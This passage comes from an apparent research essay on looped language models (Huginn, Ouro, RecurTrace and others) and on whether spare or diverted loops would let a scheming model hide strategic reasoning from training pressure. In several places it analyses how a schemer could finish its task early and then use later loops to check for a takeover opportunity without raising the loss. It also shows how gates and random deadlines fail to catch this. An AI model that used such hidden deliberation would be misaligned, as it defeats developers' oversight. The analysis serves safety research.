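A model can benefit from 32 loops in two ways. It might work through a chain of inferences, with each loop building on the previous loop's conclusion, or it might repeatedly improve a single rough answer. A schemer's strategic reasoning would need something like the chain of inferences.

Much of what researchers have observed looks like the second. Geiping and colleagues compared the state after each loop with the state after 128 and found that many tokens settle. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that Huginn's state and attention patterns changed less and less over 32 loops, measured on 1,000 passages. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, count a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per loop and the change stays below that threshold. By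 this measure, tokens settle after different numbers of loops, sometimes before earlier tokens in the text.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results directly. They gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer without writing out its steps, and translated its state into words after each layer. If the loops carried out successive steps, the intermediate result should become prominent before the final answer. They examined 67 problems with single-digit results that Huginn had answered correctly. Both numbers quickly became more prominent in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. At around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most examples. This might mean that the model was checking the answer against the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues leave that open.

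They acknowledge that their method has limits. The translation was unreliable. One method translated the state at the block's fourth layer into words like "friendships", while another translated the same state into digits. Each loop also contains four layers, so the model could multiply and add within a single loop, and a reading taken once per loop would miss the order. Huginn also got only 19% of the full problem set right, so it may not be a good model for studying skilled reasoning.

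A second test doesn't depend on reading the state. Lu and colleagues ran Huginn on GSM8K without written reasoning, and it solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops, 4.5% with eight and 4.9% with 32. The score then stayed level up to 256 loops, eight times as many as in training. With written reasoning, Huginn solved between 25% and 38%, depending on how strict the marking was about answer format. The computation in Huginn's loops is therefore a poor substitute for its written reasoning.

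With different training, a model can learn to use its loops as successive steps. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, added loops to a model with half a billion parameters and supervised the intermediate results during training. The model learned to compute one step of the task per loop. It kept doing so when later training graded only final answers, and it stayed at least 70% accurate up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times as many as in its training. This result comes from one small model on a narrow task, but it suggests that Huginn's apparent lack of stepwise reasoning is due to its training rather than to looping itself. Training on ordinary text put little pressure on Huginn to use its loops as a chain of steps and included no examples of how to do so.

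### Adding loops to an existing model

Developers can make a looped model from one that has already been trained. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three published models with about a billion parameters each. They kept 16 of TinyLlama's 22 layers, using four as the prelude, eight as the shared block and four as the coda. They then trained the converted model on 26 billion tokens of web text to repair the damage from the conversion, and on another 26 billion tokens that included maths.

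The looped version trained with an average of four loops. It solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with one loop and 51.2% with 32. The original TinyLlama solved 45.2% after the same training. When both had this training, the looped version also did slightly better on all seven tests that don't involve maths, including MMLU. It had 27% fewer parameters than the original outside the parts that handle vocabulary, but at 32 loops it applies 264 layers per token, so each token takes far more computation.

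Most loops need no gradient during training, which reduces the extra computation. McLeish and colleagues count six operations per parameter per token for each of the last eight loops, which need gradients, and two for each earlier loop. By that count, adding a loop to a typical Huginn training step takes about 3 billion operations per token, compared with 9 billion for a loop with gradients. The researchers also save compute by starting with few loops and raising the average number during training, which did not harm the final loss. Such a schedule would make serial steps scarce early in training, when Carlsmith thinks differences in speed may matter more, and plentiful later.

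If a developer trains a standard transformer almost to completion and then retrofits it with loops, most of the selection for or against schemers happens while the number of serial steps is fixed and the speed penalty applies in full. But if the model has become a schemer anyway, the loops give it more serial steps in which to look for an opportunity to scheme.

### A deadline that changes at random

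Huginn's loss contains no ponder cost, but the random loop counts in training still penalise some kinds of delay. The model may run for 12 loops or 60, and its prediction comes from the state it has reached by then, so a model that has its answer ready early does well in both cases.

The size of this penalty depends on how likely a cut-off is at the moment when the delay matters. Let ℓ(r) be the loss after r loops of work on the task, and p(r) the probability that training draws r loops. A schemer that spends its first k loops on strategic reasoning has done only r − k loops of work when time runs out, which on average raises its loss by

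Σ p(r) × [ℓ(r − k) − ℓ(r)].

In a simple case, a token needs n loops of work and the loss falls by D when the last one finishes. A one-loop delay then matters only when training draws exactly n loops. Under Huginn's distribution, training draws exactly 24 loops about 2.9% of the time and exactly eight about 0.6% of the time. If D is one nat, the delay adds about 0.029 nats to the expected loss for a token that needs 24 loops and 0.006 for one that needs eight. These penalties are of the same order as the 0.01 per step that Graves used in some experiments. For tokens that need only two or three loops, the penalty almost vanishes because training hardly ever stops the model that early.

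The gradient is even less sensitive to such delays than the loss. Training backpropagates errors through only the last eight loops, so the gradient doesn't reach strategic reasoning in the first loop unless training samples eight loops or fewer, which happens in about 1.5% of steps. In the other steps, gradient descent can make the model work faster in its final loops, but it gets no direct signal that the model would have finished sooner without the strategic reasoning at the start. Since every loop uses the same parameters, changes that improve the late loops might remove that reasoning by accident, but they might equally leave it in place.

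Random loop counts, unlike a ponder cost, do not penalise computation that comes after the answer. In Huginn's training, a model that finishes the task by loop 10 and keeps computing until loop 30 has the same loss as one that does nothing after loop 10, as long as the answer stays intact. A schemer could therefore do the task first, then check for an opportunity and change its answer only if it found one. Training would never present a genuine opportunity, so the answer would stay the same and the check would not increase the loss. If training stopped the model before the check had run, the answer would already be in place, so the loss would not increase then either.

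This order of work suits the checking part of strategic reasoning better than the decision to perform well in training. If a schemer must reason its way to that decision before it tries at all, its answer is delayed and random cut-offs penalise it. Carlsmith thinks a schemer could instead have the decision stored, which would avoid the delay.

Developers may stop using random loop counts in training, because random counts reduce performance at the number of loops a model will actually use. Huang and colleagues trained looped models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and an average of five loops. Models always trained with five loops performed best when tested with five and much worse with other numbers, while models trained with random counts did well over the whole range but somewhat worse at five. A fixed count gives the model a fixed deadline, like a standard transformer's, so it makes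 no difference whether strategic reasoning comes before or after the task, provided both fit. Huang and colleagues also fixed the count at six loops when they later trained one of their models by reinforcement learning. If other developers do the same, models won't face the pressure from random deadlines during the stage of training in which they learn to pursue goals.

### What a model could do with spare loops

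When further loops no longer improve the prediction, a model can't necessarily use them for something else. If the state has completely stopped changing, each further loop applies the same block to the same numbers and gets the same result, so it adds no new reasoning. To deliberate after finishing the task, a model must keep changing part of its state without disturbing the part that holds the answer.

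Huginn's states leave some room for this because they still change slightly, by under 2% per loop. Geiping and colleagues also found tokens whose states never settle. In a problem about a three-egg omelette, the state for the token "3" keeps circling. Other states drift steadily in one direction, which they suggest could let the model count iterations. Nobody has shown that these movements carry out reasoning, let alone reasoning unrelated to the task.

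Training with random loop counts discourages movement that would alter the prediction, because a state that drifts away from a good answer raises the loss when the sampled count is high. It doesn't discourage movement that the coda ignores. Backpropagating through only a few loops also seems to help states settle. Huang and colleagues trained models at exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% with gradients through all five loops, but by at most 2% with gradients through only the last two.

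A developer can remove spare loops at inference. The early-exit rule stops looping on a token once its prediction has settled, which also ends any hidden deliberation that hasn't yet affected the prediction. This saves compute and limits a schemer that finishes the task before looking for an opportunity to scheme. Setting the model to 128 loops for every token uses more compute and gives such a schemer more room, including loops that training seldom or never exercised.

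Two changes to how Huginn runs could let hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next. Normally, each loop on a token reads what earlier tokens stored at the same loop. To save memory, a developer can keep only what each earlier token stored at its final loop, which barely affects Huginn's accuracy. The first loop on a new token can then read results that took 32 loops to compute on the previous one. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which let the model settle one or two loops sooner. In both cases, a chain of serial steps can run across many tokens without passing through text. Pre-training loops all the tokens of a text in parallel, so it didn't train Huginn to use such a chain, and it is unclear how well the model could do so.

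### From a share of depth to a loss

At about ten serial steps per layer, Carlsmith's ten steps of strategic reasoning would occupy one layer. The share of Huginn's depth that this represents falls as the number of loops rises:

| Loops | Effective depth | Share taken by one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 36 | 2.8% |
| 32 | 132 | 0.76% |
| 128 | 516 | 0.19% |

At 32 loops, the share is close to the 0.8% for a standard transformer with 120 layers. Huginn therefore trained with about as many serial steps per token as a large standard transformer has, but with far fewer parameters. The share drops well below 0.8% only when someone runs Huginn for more loops.

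These percentages assume that strategic reasoning happens once. But the loops share the same block, so a layer devoted entirely to strategic reasoning would do it in every loop and take up a quarter of the block's depth. To do the reasoning only once, the model would have to switch it on in one loop and off in the others, using only the information in its state about which loop it is in.

Even if the shares are right, how much a schemer loses depends on what the displaced layer would have contributed, and in Huginn this varies widely by task. On SciQ, Huginn scored the same with 16 loops as with 32, so giving up half its loops would not have measurably lowered its score. On ARC-Easy, each loop between the fourth and the eighth added about 2.2 percentage points on average, and each loop between the 16th and the 32nd added about 0.1. Huginn mostly fails to add three-digit numbers with fewer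 than 17 loops, so a model limited to about 17 could get the answer wrong if it gave up one.

A change that has little effect on the loss can still greatly reduce reward. Huang and colleagues had their largest model read prompts with two loops instead of five, while still using five to write its answers. Perplexity rose only from 3.07 to 3.11, or about 0.013 nats per token, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.9% to 33.1%. A schemer that diverted those loops might therefore be penalised very little in pre-training but heavily in reinforcement learning on such problems.

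## Ouro: few loops and a learned decision to stop

Huginn runs a small block of layers as many times as the user chooses. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, and a learned gate can stop the computation on a token sooner. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48, so four loops give them effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. If each layer performs about ten serial steps, Carlsmith's ten steps of strategic reasoning would take up 1% of the smaller model's depth and 0.5% of the larger one's, much as in a large standard transformer.

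Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, but for the first three trillion tokens the loss kept spiking and the gradients oscillated. They suspect that small disturbances grew as gradients passed back repeatedly through the same layers. They cut the number of loops to four for the rest of training. A looped architecture has no built-in limit on serial steps, but here unstable training limited the number of loops.

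On most benchmarks the smaller Ouro does about as well as Qwen3-4B, a standard model with four billion parameters. It solves 78.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, and 82.4% of the harder maths problems in MATH500, compared with 59.6%. On MMLU it scores 67%, compared with 73%. The larger Ouro compares similarly with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of looping, because the models learned from different data and Ouro's later training stages used a lot of maths and code. Ouro also doesn't save much computation, since using 1.4 billion parameters four times takes roughly as many operations per token as using 5.6 billion once.

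Zhu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, training looped and standard models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens. At equal effective depth, the standard models, which had separate parameters for every layer, scored higher at every size, so repeating layers helped less than adding new ones. With four loops, the gap in average benchmark score was 3.9 percentage points for the smallest models and 2.5 for the largest.

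### Storing facts and combining them

The benefit of repeating layers depends on the task. To measure storage, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people and calculated how much information each model retained. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not increase their capacity for facts.

Looping helped a great deal when models had to combine what they knew. In one task, they had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, the best of three runs was 11.0% correct for a three-layer model, 34.8% for a twelve-layer model, and 92.2% for three layers looped four times. In another task, models learned facts about invented people and then answered questions that required following three relationships in a row, starting,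 for example, with someone's instructor and then that instructor's teacher. Models with more loops generally needed fewer examples to learn this.

The same pattern appears in the smaller Ouro model's MMLU scores. From one loop to four, its score rose from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% on formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% on global facts.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, had already argued that many reasoning problems need depth but few parameters. A single layer looped twelve times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, nearly matching a twelve-layer network's 100%, whereas one layer used once got none right. On artificial maths problems, one layer looped eight times equalled an eight-layer network at 73.2%. They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, starting from a 24-layer model with a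 billion parameters, and compared it with smaller and looped versions:

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

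In the simple reasoning tasks, a model must follow assignments such as a = 1, c = a, and give the value of c. Four layers looped six times did this better than 24 separate layers, despite much worse perplexity. Saunshi and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards reasoning, and leave open why it arises. They also produced it without looping, by training a 24-layer model with an extra loss term that pushed successive blocks to have similar parameters. The model's perplexity barely changed, and its score on the maths problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%.

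Strategic reasoning looks much more like combining facts than storing them. A schemer has to combine its goal, the fact that it is in training, and what training rewards. Loops make combining facts easier but don't add storage, so a looped model gains less than a deeper standard model from storing a conclusion it could work out afresh. This favours schemers that derive their strategy each time, the kind that a penalty on computation discourages most.

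### What one layer is worth

Saunshi and colleagues trained a four-layer model with between one and twelve loops and found that accuracy followed a simple curve:

accuracy ≈ α × ln(D) + β,

where D is the effective depth and α depends on the type of task. This supplies a rough version of V, the reward a model earns from N steps of work. If a schemer diverts k of N layers, the curve puts its loss at

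α × ln(N ÷ (N − k)) ≈ α × k ÷ N.

The table's scores for four layers with one and six loops imply that α is about 21 percentage points for simple reasoning and under three for recalling facts. Losing one layer out of 24 would then reduce the simple reasoning score by about 0.9 points and the recall score by 0.1. At Ouro's depth of 96, if the curve holds that far, the simple reasoning score would fall by about 0.2 points. Doubling the number of loops halves the schemer's loss, but never brings it to zero. The estimate is crude because each point on the curve comes from a separately trained model, and because pre-training doesn't select for test accuracy.

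It also treats strategic reasoning as a fixed number of steps, which might be too many. Saunshi and colleagues prove that T loops can reproduce T steps of chain of thought, but for some problems a looped transformer needs far fewer loops than the chain has links. One of their proofs has a single layer combine n elements in sequence using a number of loops that grows only with log n. Zhu and colleagues prove something similar for finding out whether a path connects two points in a network of facts, some in the prompt and some stored in the parameters. Each loop joins pairs of known paths, so the reach roughly doubles. If the longest of the shortest connecting paths has D links, the number of loops is

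1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉,

or five for a ten-link chain. The price is width: every loop considers all pairs of points at once. The proof also lets every token attend to every other, which Ouro's attention doesn't allow, since each token can attend only to earlier ones. Still, it gives a concrete case of the possibility Carlsmith raised, that a model could do strategic reasoning in parallel and so need less serial time than the length of the argument suggests.

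### A gate with no price per loop

After each loop t, Ouro's exit gate computes a stopping value from the current state hₜ,

λₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are the gate's parameters. As in PonderNet, λₜ applies only if the model has not stopped already, so the overall chance of stopping at loop t is

p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the fourth loop receives whatever probability is left. Ouro doesn't draw a stopping point at random. It adds up p(1), p(2) and so on and stops once the total reaches a threshold q that the user sets. With gate values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the running totals are 0.1, 0.37, 0.81 and 1, so the model stops after three loops at q = 0.5 and runs all four at q = 0.9.

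The gate learns in two stages. During pre-training it learns together with the rest of the model. The model makes a prediction after every loop, and if ℓ(t) is the loss of the prediction after loop t, the training loss for each token is

Σ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p), with H(p) = −Σ p(t) × ln p(t).

Without the term H, which is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, the gate would tend to always stop at the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then get more training, which improves them further and leads the gate to give them still more weight. The coefficient of H, β, was 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

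Rewarding entropy amounts to using a prior that gives each of the four loops an equal chance of being the last. PonderNet's prior favours early stopping and so penalises each extra step, but Ouro's does not. A gate that is certain to run all four loops has zero entropy, as does one that is certain to stop after the first. Zhu and colleagues chose the equal prior partly because it trained better. In tests on a 776-million-parameter model, priors that favoured early stopping gave a higher training loss, and the loss rose with the strength of the preference, so a developer who penalises loops in this way has to accept a worse model.

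For given losses, the stopping probabilities that minimise this objective are proportional to e^(−ℓ(t)/β). At β = 0.05, a loop that lowers the loss by 0.05 nats gets about 2.7 times the stopping probability of the loop before it, while a loop that leaves the loss unchanged gets the same probability. Suppose a model finishes its task in loop two and uses loops three and four for strategic reasoning that doesn't alter its prediction. The optimal gate would then give loops two, three and four equal probability. Pre-training therefore doesn't train the gate to stop at loop two, and it doesn't penalise the model for using the later loops.

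The training loss penalises delay. If a model uses a loop for strategy before starting the task, every later prediction is one loop behind, and each counts towards the loss in proportion to p(t). In a small model with four loops, Zhu and colleagues measured average weights of 0.04%, 8.6%, 37.9% and 53.5% on MMLU questions. The first prediction counts for so little that a schemer could use the first loop for something else with almost no increase in loss, provided it caught up by the second or third. In their smallest models, the loss after the early loops rose as training went on, apparently because training improved the late predictions by making the early ones worse.

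### Teaching the gate when to stop

In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token and each loop after the first, they measure how much the loop has just lowered the loss,

Iₜ = max(0, ℓ(t − 1) − ℓ(t)),

and turn the improvement into a target for the probability of continuing:

wₜ = σ(50 × (Iₜ − 0.005)).

Training then moves 1 − λₜ towards wₜ. An improvement of 0.005 nats gives a target of 0.5, and larger improvements favour continuing:

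| Improvement in the last loop (nats) | Target probability of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the target as approaching zero when the model should stop, but with these constants it never drops below 0.44, so how often Ouro stops after a useless loop depends on the user's threshold q. Suppose the gate almost never stops after loop one and loops two and three don't change the loss. If the gate matches its targets, the chance that it has stopped is 0.56 by the end of loop two and 0.81 by the end of loop three. With q = 0.5 the model stops after the second loop, while with q = 0.9 it runs all four.

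On MMLU, the retrained gate reached about 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% for the gate from pre-training and 67% for the full four loops. A much simpler rule, stopping when the state changes by less than a set amount, came within a point or two of the retrained gate's accuracy.

### What the gate cuts off and what it leaves in

This gate works against a schemer that finishes the task early and deliberates afterwards. Loops after the answer bring no improvement, so a user who sets a low threshold will cut most of them off. But the target is based on the loop that has just run, so the gate can prevent only the useless loops after the first.

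The gate's training does not discourage strategic reasoning inside a useful loop. One loop of the smaller Ouro contains 24 layers, or about 240 serial steps by Carlsmith's estimate. His ten steps of strategic reasoning would fill one layer, about 4% of the loop. If the whole loop lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, the gate's target for continuing is 0.90, whatever that one layer does. The gate is trained only on the change in loss from each loop, which doesn't distinguish a loop that uses all 24 layers for the task from one that gets the same result with 23.

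Inside the loop, the only pressure left is the ordinary one that the diverted layer could have helped with the task. As in Huginn, that layer would be unavailable for the task in every loop, so the model loses 4% of its depth rather than 1%, unless it can switch the reasoning off in some loops. If the ten steps run in parallel with useful work, this pressure largely disappears.

The second stage freezes the parameters that hold the model's goals and carry out its reasoning, so it cannot make a schemer less likely. It only restricts how much computation an existing model gets when people use it. Neither stage includes a genuine opportunity to take over. If one arose, the fixed limit of four loops would restrict the model's computation more reliably than the gate, provided the developer enforces that limit.

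Reinforcement learning, probably the stage that matters most for goals, didn't use the gate. The software that generates text quickly during this stage requires every token to take the same path through the model. Zhu and colleagues first tried to imitate early stopping by generating with all four loops and grading the output of an earlier one, then tried fixing the number at four. Neither attempt improved on the model they already had. The model trained with four loops still sometimes used fewer when the gate was switched back on, and they could not explain why. But nothing in that training penalized loops that didn't help with the task.

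### Past the fourth loop

Ouro gets worse when it runs for more loops than it did in training. The table shows the accuracy of the two base models on MMLU. It also shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, for the versions that Zhu and colleagues trained further to write out their reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
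| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Huginn's scores stayed level when it ran far beyond its usual number of loops. The larger Ouro model was trained with four loops, and running it for eight cut its OlympiadBench score almost in half. A user has no reason to supply loops that damage the answers, and a schemer that got them anyway would have to keep its answer from getting worse while using them for something else. A schemer would have a little room within the four trained loops, because the fourth adds about one point or less on all four tests. A model that could do the task in three loops and use the other for something else would score almost as well on these tests.

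The loops up to the fourth seem to change the model's answer rather than just refine it. When the smaller Ouro judged whether two questions mean the same thing, its answer after loop two matched its answer after loop four in only 361 of 1,000 cases, which is surprisingly low for a yes-or-no question. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the later loops do real reasoning. The answers after loop two could also simply be poor, which would fit the small weight they get in training. After the fourth loop, successive answers almost always agree.

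Both models improved past the fourth loop on one measure, a test of harmful requests, where they gave fewer harmful answers as the number of loops rose, up to eight. This has no clear bearing on scheming, since a schemer would also want to pass such a test.

### Other ways to set the number of loops

Several designs from 2026, including *LoopFormer*, let one trained model run at different depths. *RecurTrace* adds loops to frozen Qwen3 models and trains a halting unit to take every later loop into account, whereas Ouro's gate is trained on the effect of the most recent loop. Suppose the losses after each of four loops are 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5, because the model spent its second loop on something other than the task. After loop two, Ouro's target favours stopping, while the target in *RecurTrace* is to continue. Taking later loops into account protects useful computation that needs several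 loops to pay off, but it also protects a loop spent on strategic reasoning instead of the task, provided the model then returns to the task.

The researchers also tested ACT and PonderNet, older methods that penalize computation, on the same looped model with 1.7 billion parameters. At all three penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, both methods stopped after one loop on every question. Accuracy on MathQA, a set of maths questions, was therefore 50.0%, when two loops would have given 54.7%. The researchers note that this may happen only when the penalty is added to a frozen model, which cannot adapt to it. Their own unit tended to do much the same, so they had to impose a minimum of two loops. With that minimum, about 65 of 2,400 questions got more than two loops, and these accounted for the entire further gain, to 56.9%. The average was only 2.04 loops, although the model computed for much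 longer on a small number of inputs.

*RecurTrace* also lets each looped layer read its own output from up to three earlier loops, so partial results don't have to stay in the current state. This raised accuracy from 38.5% to 56.2% on newly generated problems that required tracking a system's state through more steps than in training. This memory could also make it easier for a model to deliberate without disturbing its answer than it is in Huginn.

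Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, use a gate that never stops the loop. It decides, separately for every number in a token's state, how much of the old value to keep:

new state = g × old state + (1 − g) × output of the block.

Training starts with g at about 0.98, so each loop changes almost nothing at first, and the model has to learn which numbers to overwrite. Training doesn't penalize the model for each loop it runs. It picks the number of loops uniformly at random from one to the maximum R, and the finished model keeps about 92% of its accuracy when it runs half of its loops.

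Drawing loop counts evenly from a short range penalises delay much more than Huginn's method did. In the simple case used for Huginn, where finishing the task lowers the loss by one nat, a one-loop delay with R = 8 adds 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125 nats to the expected loss, compared with 0.029 in Huginn for a token that needs 24 loops. The penalty is just as large for tokens that need only one or two loops, for which Huginn's method barely penalised delay. Computation after the answer still adds nothing to the loss, and the model of Hegazy and colleagues can readily preserve an answer while it continues computing, because its gate can hold some numbers fixed while others change.

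## What one more loop is worth: the scaling-law studies of 2026

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers find them by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. They can show how much worse a model performs when it repeats layers instead of adding new ones. Two studies from April 2026 fitted scaling laws for looped language models, and their results let us estimate how many parameters a serial step is worth. Carlsmith lacked this figure when he weighed a schemer's extra computation against its simpler goal.

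### Loops against new layers

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares models that all have an effective depth of 20 layers. The standard model has 20 separate layers. Each looped model has two layers, then a shared block of 16/r layers that runs r times, then two more layers. At a given width, all four designs do nearly the same amount of computation per token, but those with more loops have fewer parameters.

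The study covers 116 training runs at six compute budgets, the largest about 46 times the smallest. At each budget the researchers trained models of several widths, using less text for the wider ones, and compared the best result for each design. The table shows losses in nats, averaged over three runs at the largest budget. The last column gives the range over all six budgets.

| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Parameters at equal width | Loss | Gap to the standard model |
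|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | 2.311 | |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 2.340 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 2.362 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 2.403 | 0.09–0.12 |

Looping made the loss worse at every budget, and more loops made it even worse. The gap shrank as budgets grew, but it had almost stopped shrinking at the largest budget. The researchers then trained one standard model and one four-loop model with about 20 times that much compute, and the looped model's loss was still 0.061 nats higher.

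To put all four designs on one curve, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the law

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β).

L is the loss, D the number of training tokens, N_once the number of parameters the model uses once per token, and N_rec the number in the shared block. E is the part of the loss that adding parameters or data cannot remove. The expression in brackets is the effective parameter count, which is the size of a standard model that would reach the same loss on the same text.

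The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps. If φ were 1, running a block eight times would be as good as having eight separate blocks, and if it were 0, the seven repeats would add nothing. The best fit is φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, a parameter in the block counts as about 1.4 separate parameters when the model uses it twice, 1.9 at four uses and 2.6 at eight, with the eighth use adding only about 0.15.

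Suppose a developer takes a standard 20-layer model with a billion parameters and replaces its middle 16 layers with four layers looped four times. The new model has about 410 million parameters. Each looped layer counts as 1.89 separate layers, so the model performs like one with 4 + 1.89 × 4 ≈ 11.6 layers, or 58% of the original 20. It therefore predicts text about as well as a standard model with 580 million parameters, but it needs as much computation per training token as the original billion-parameter model.

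This exponent matters for the speed penalty. At φ = 0, a schemer could use every loop after the first for strategy without raising its loss. At φ = 1, diverting a loop would raise loss as much as diverting the same number of layers in a standard transformer. The measured value lies between the two, which suggests that looping weakens the penalty but leaves a substantial part of it.

The value of a loop also depends on the task. When the researchers fitted the same law to particular kinds of test, φ rose to 0.58 for recalling facts and 0.71 for answering questions about a passage. Results for maths word problems and simple reasoning were too noisy to fit. But in the large pair of models, the looped one, with 41% as many parameters, trailed by 0.081 nats on facts and led by 0.005 on simple reasoning. With only one pair of runs, the difference could be chance, but it agrees with Saunshi and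 colleagues' finding that reasoning needs depth more than parameters. If loops are nearly as good as new layers for reasoning, then on reasoning tasks a schemer that diverts a loop gives up nearly as much as it would by diverting a layer in a standard transformer.

### How training changes the value of a loop

The exponent depends on how the model is built and trained, as Schwethelm and colleagues show with two changes. The first is truncated backpropagation, which Huginn's developers used to save memory. In this version, gradients flow through only the last half of the loops. This saves about 30% of the training computation per token, which the researchers used to train on more text. The loss fell, but φ dropped from 0.45 to 0.38. (The starting value differs slightly from 0.46 because these comparisons use only the four smaller budgets.) The models improved because they saw more data, but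 their loops became less useful, probably because the early loops get too little training signal.

The other change, hyperconnections, gives the model two parallel copies of its state and lets it learn how to mix them between loops. This also lowered the loss, and φ rose to 0.65. With two loops, the model matched or beat the standard one at some budgets. The comparison somewhat favors looping because the standard model had no hyperconnections, though the researchers expect that adding them would have made only a modest difference.

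Looped designs that make better use of their loops should therefore penalise a schemer more for wasting one. Developers have a commercial reason to raise φ, because a higher value gives them a better model for the same compute. Truncated backpropagation lowers φ, but it is popular because it makes training cheaper.

### Loops against more text

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) judged looping more favourably in *Parcae*. They asked how best to use extra computation when the number of parameters is fixed, as when a model has to fit on a small device. Their models loop the middle third of the layers. Earlier looped models often failed in training because the state grew with each pass, so theirs shrink the state carried over from the previous loop before adding new results.

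The researchers trained models with 140 and 370 million parameters at fixed compute budgets. They varied the average number of loops from two to twelve, using less training text for models that looped more. The table compares the model with the best average number of loops to one that doesn't loop and trains on more text. The scores are from Core, a set of language, knowledge and reasoning tests.

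| Parameters | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Best average number of loops | Core, with loops | Core, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140M | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140M | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The best looped model had a lower loss than the unlooped one at every budget, but it had better test scores only when the budget was large enough. Prairie and colleagues found that the best number of loops grows roughly as compute to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.78. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens.

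The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare looping with different alternatives. The first compares it with using the same computation for separate layers, which works better. In the second, the number of separate layers is fixed, so the alternative is training on more text, which helps a small model less and less. A developer with plenty of memory should prefer a larger standard model, but one with little memory may do better with a looped model. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, close to the 25.4 of a standard model with 1.3 billion.

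The second study also contains evidence that loops cannot fully replace parameters. Prairie and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size. The smaller model's curve levels off at a loss of 2.66 nats with unlimited loops and text. The larger model reached about 2.67 with an average of eight loops and an ordinary amount of text. The 2.66 figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data, but if it is roughly right, no amount of looping would make the smaller model much better than the larger one was with eight loops.

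Adding loops without shrinking the block also increases the computing resources needed to run a model. Schwethelm and colleagues give an example of a model with about 1.1 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. With eight loops and a full-sized block, it takes 6.4 times as much computation per token as the standard version, and an 80-gigabyte accelerator can handle 16 long texts at once, compared with 105 for the standard version. Other differences between the studies make their numbers hard to compare directly. For example, Prairie and colleagues drew loop counts at random during training and used truncated backpropagation for all their looped models.

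The budget experiments have the same implication for the speed argument whichever alternative is fairer. Each loop uses computation, so a developer seeking the lowest loss adds loops only until using that computation for more text or parameters would lower the loss further. At that point the last loop still improves predictions. The developer therefore has no reason to train a model with many loops that do nothing, which a schemer could use without making its predictions worse.

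### The price of a diverted loop

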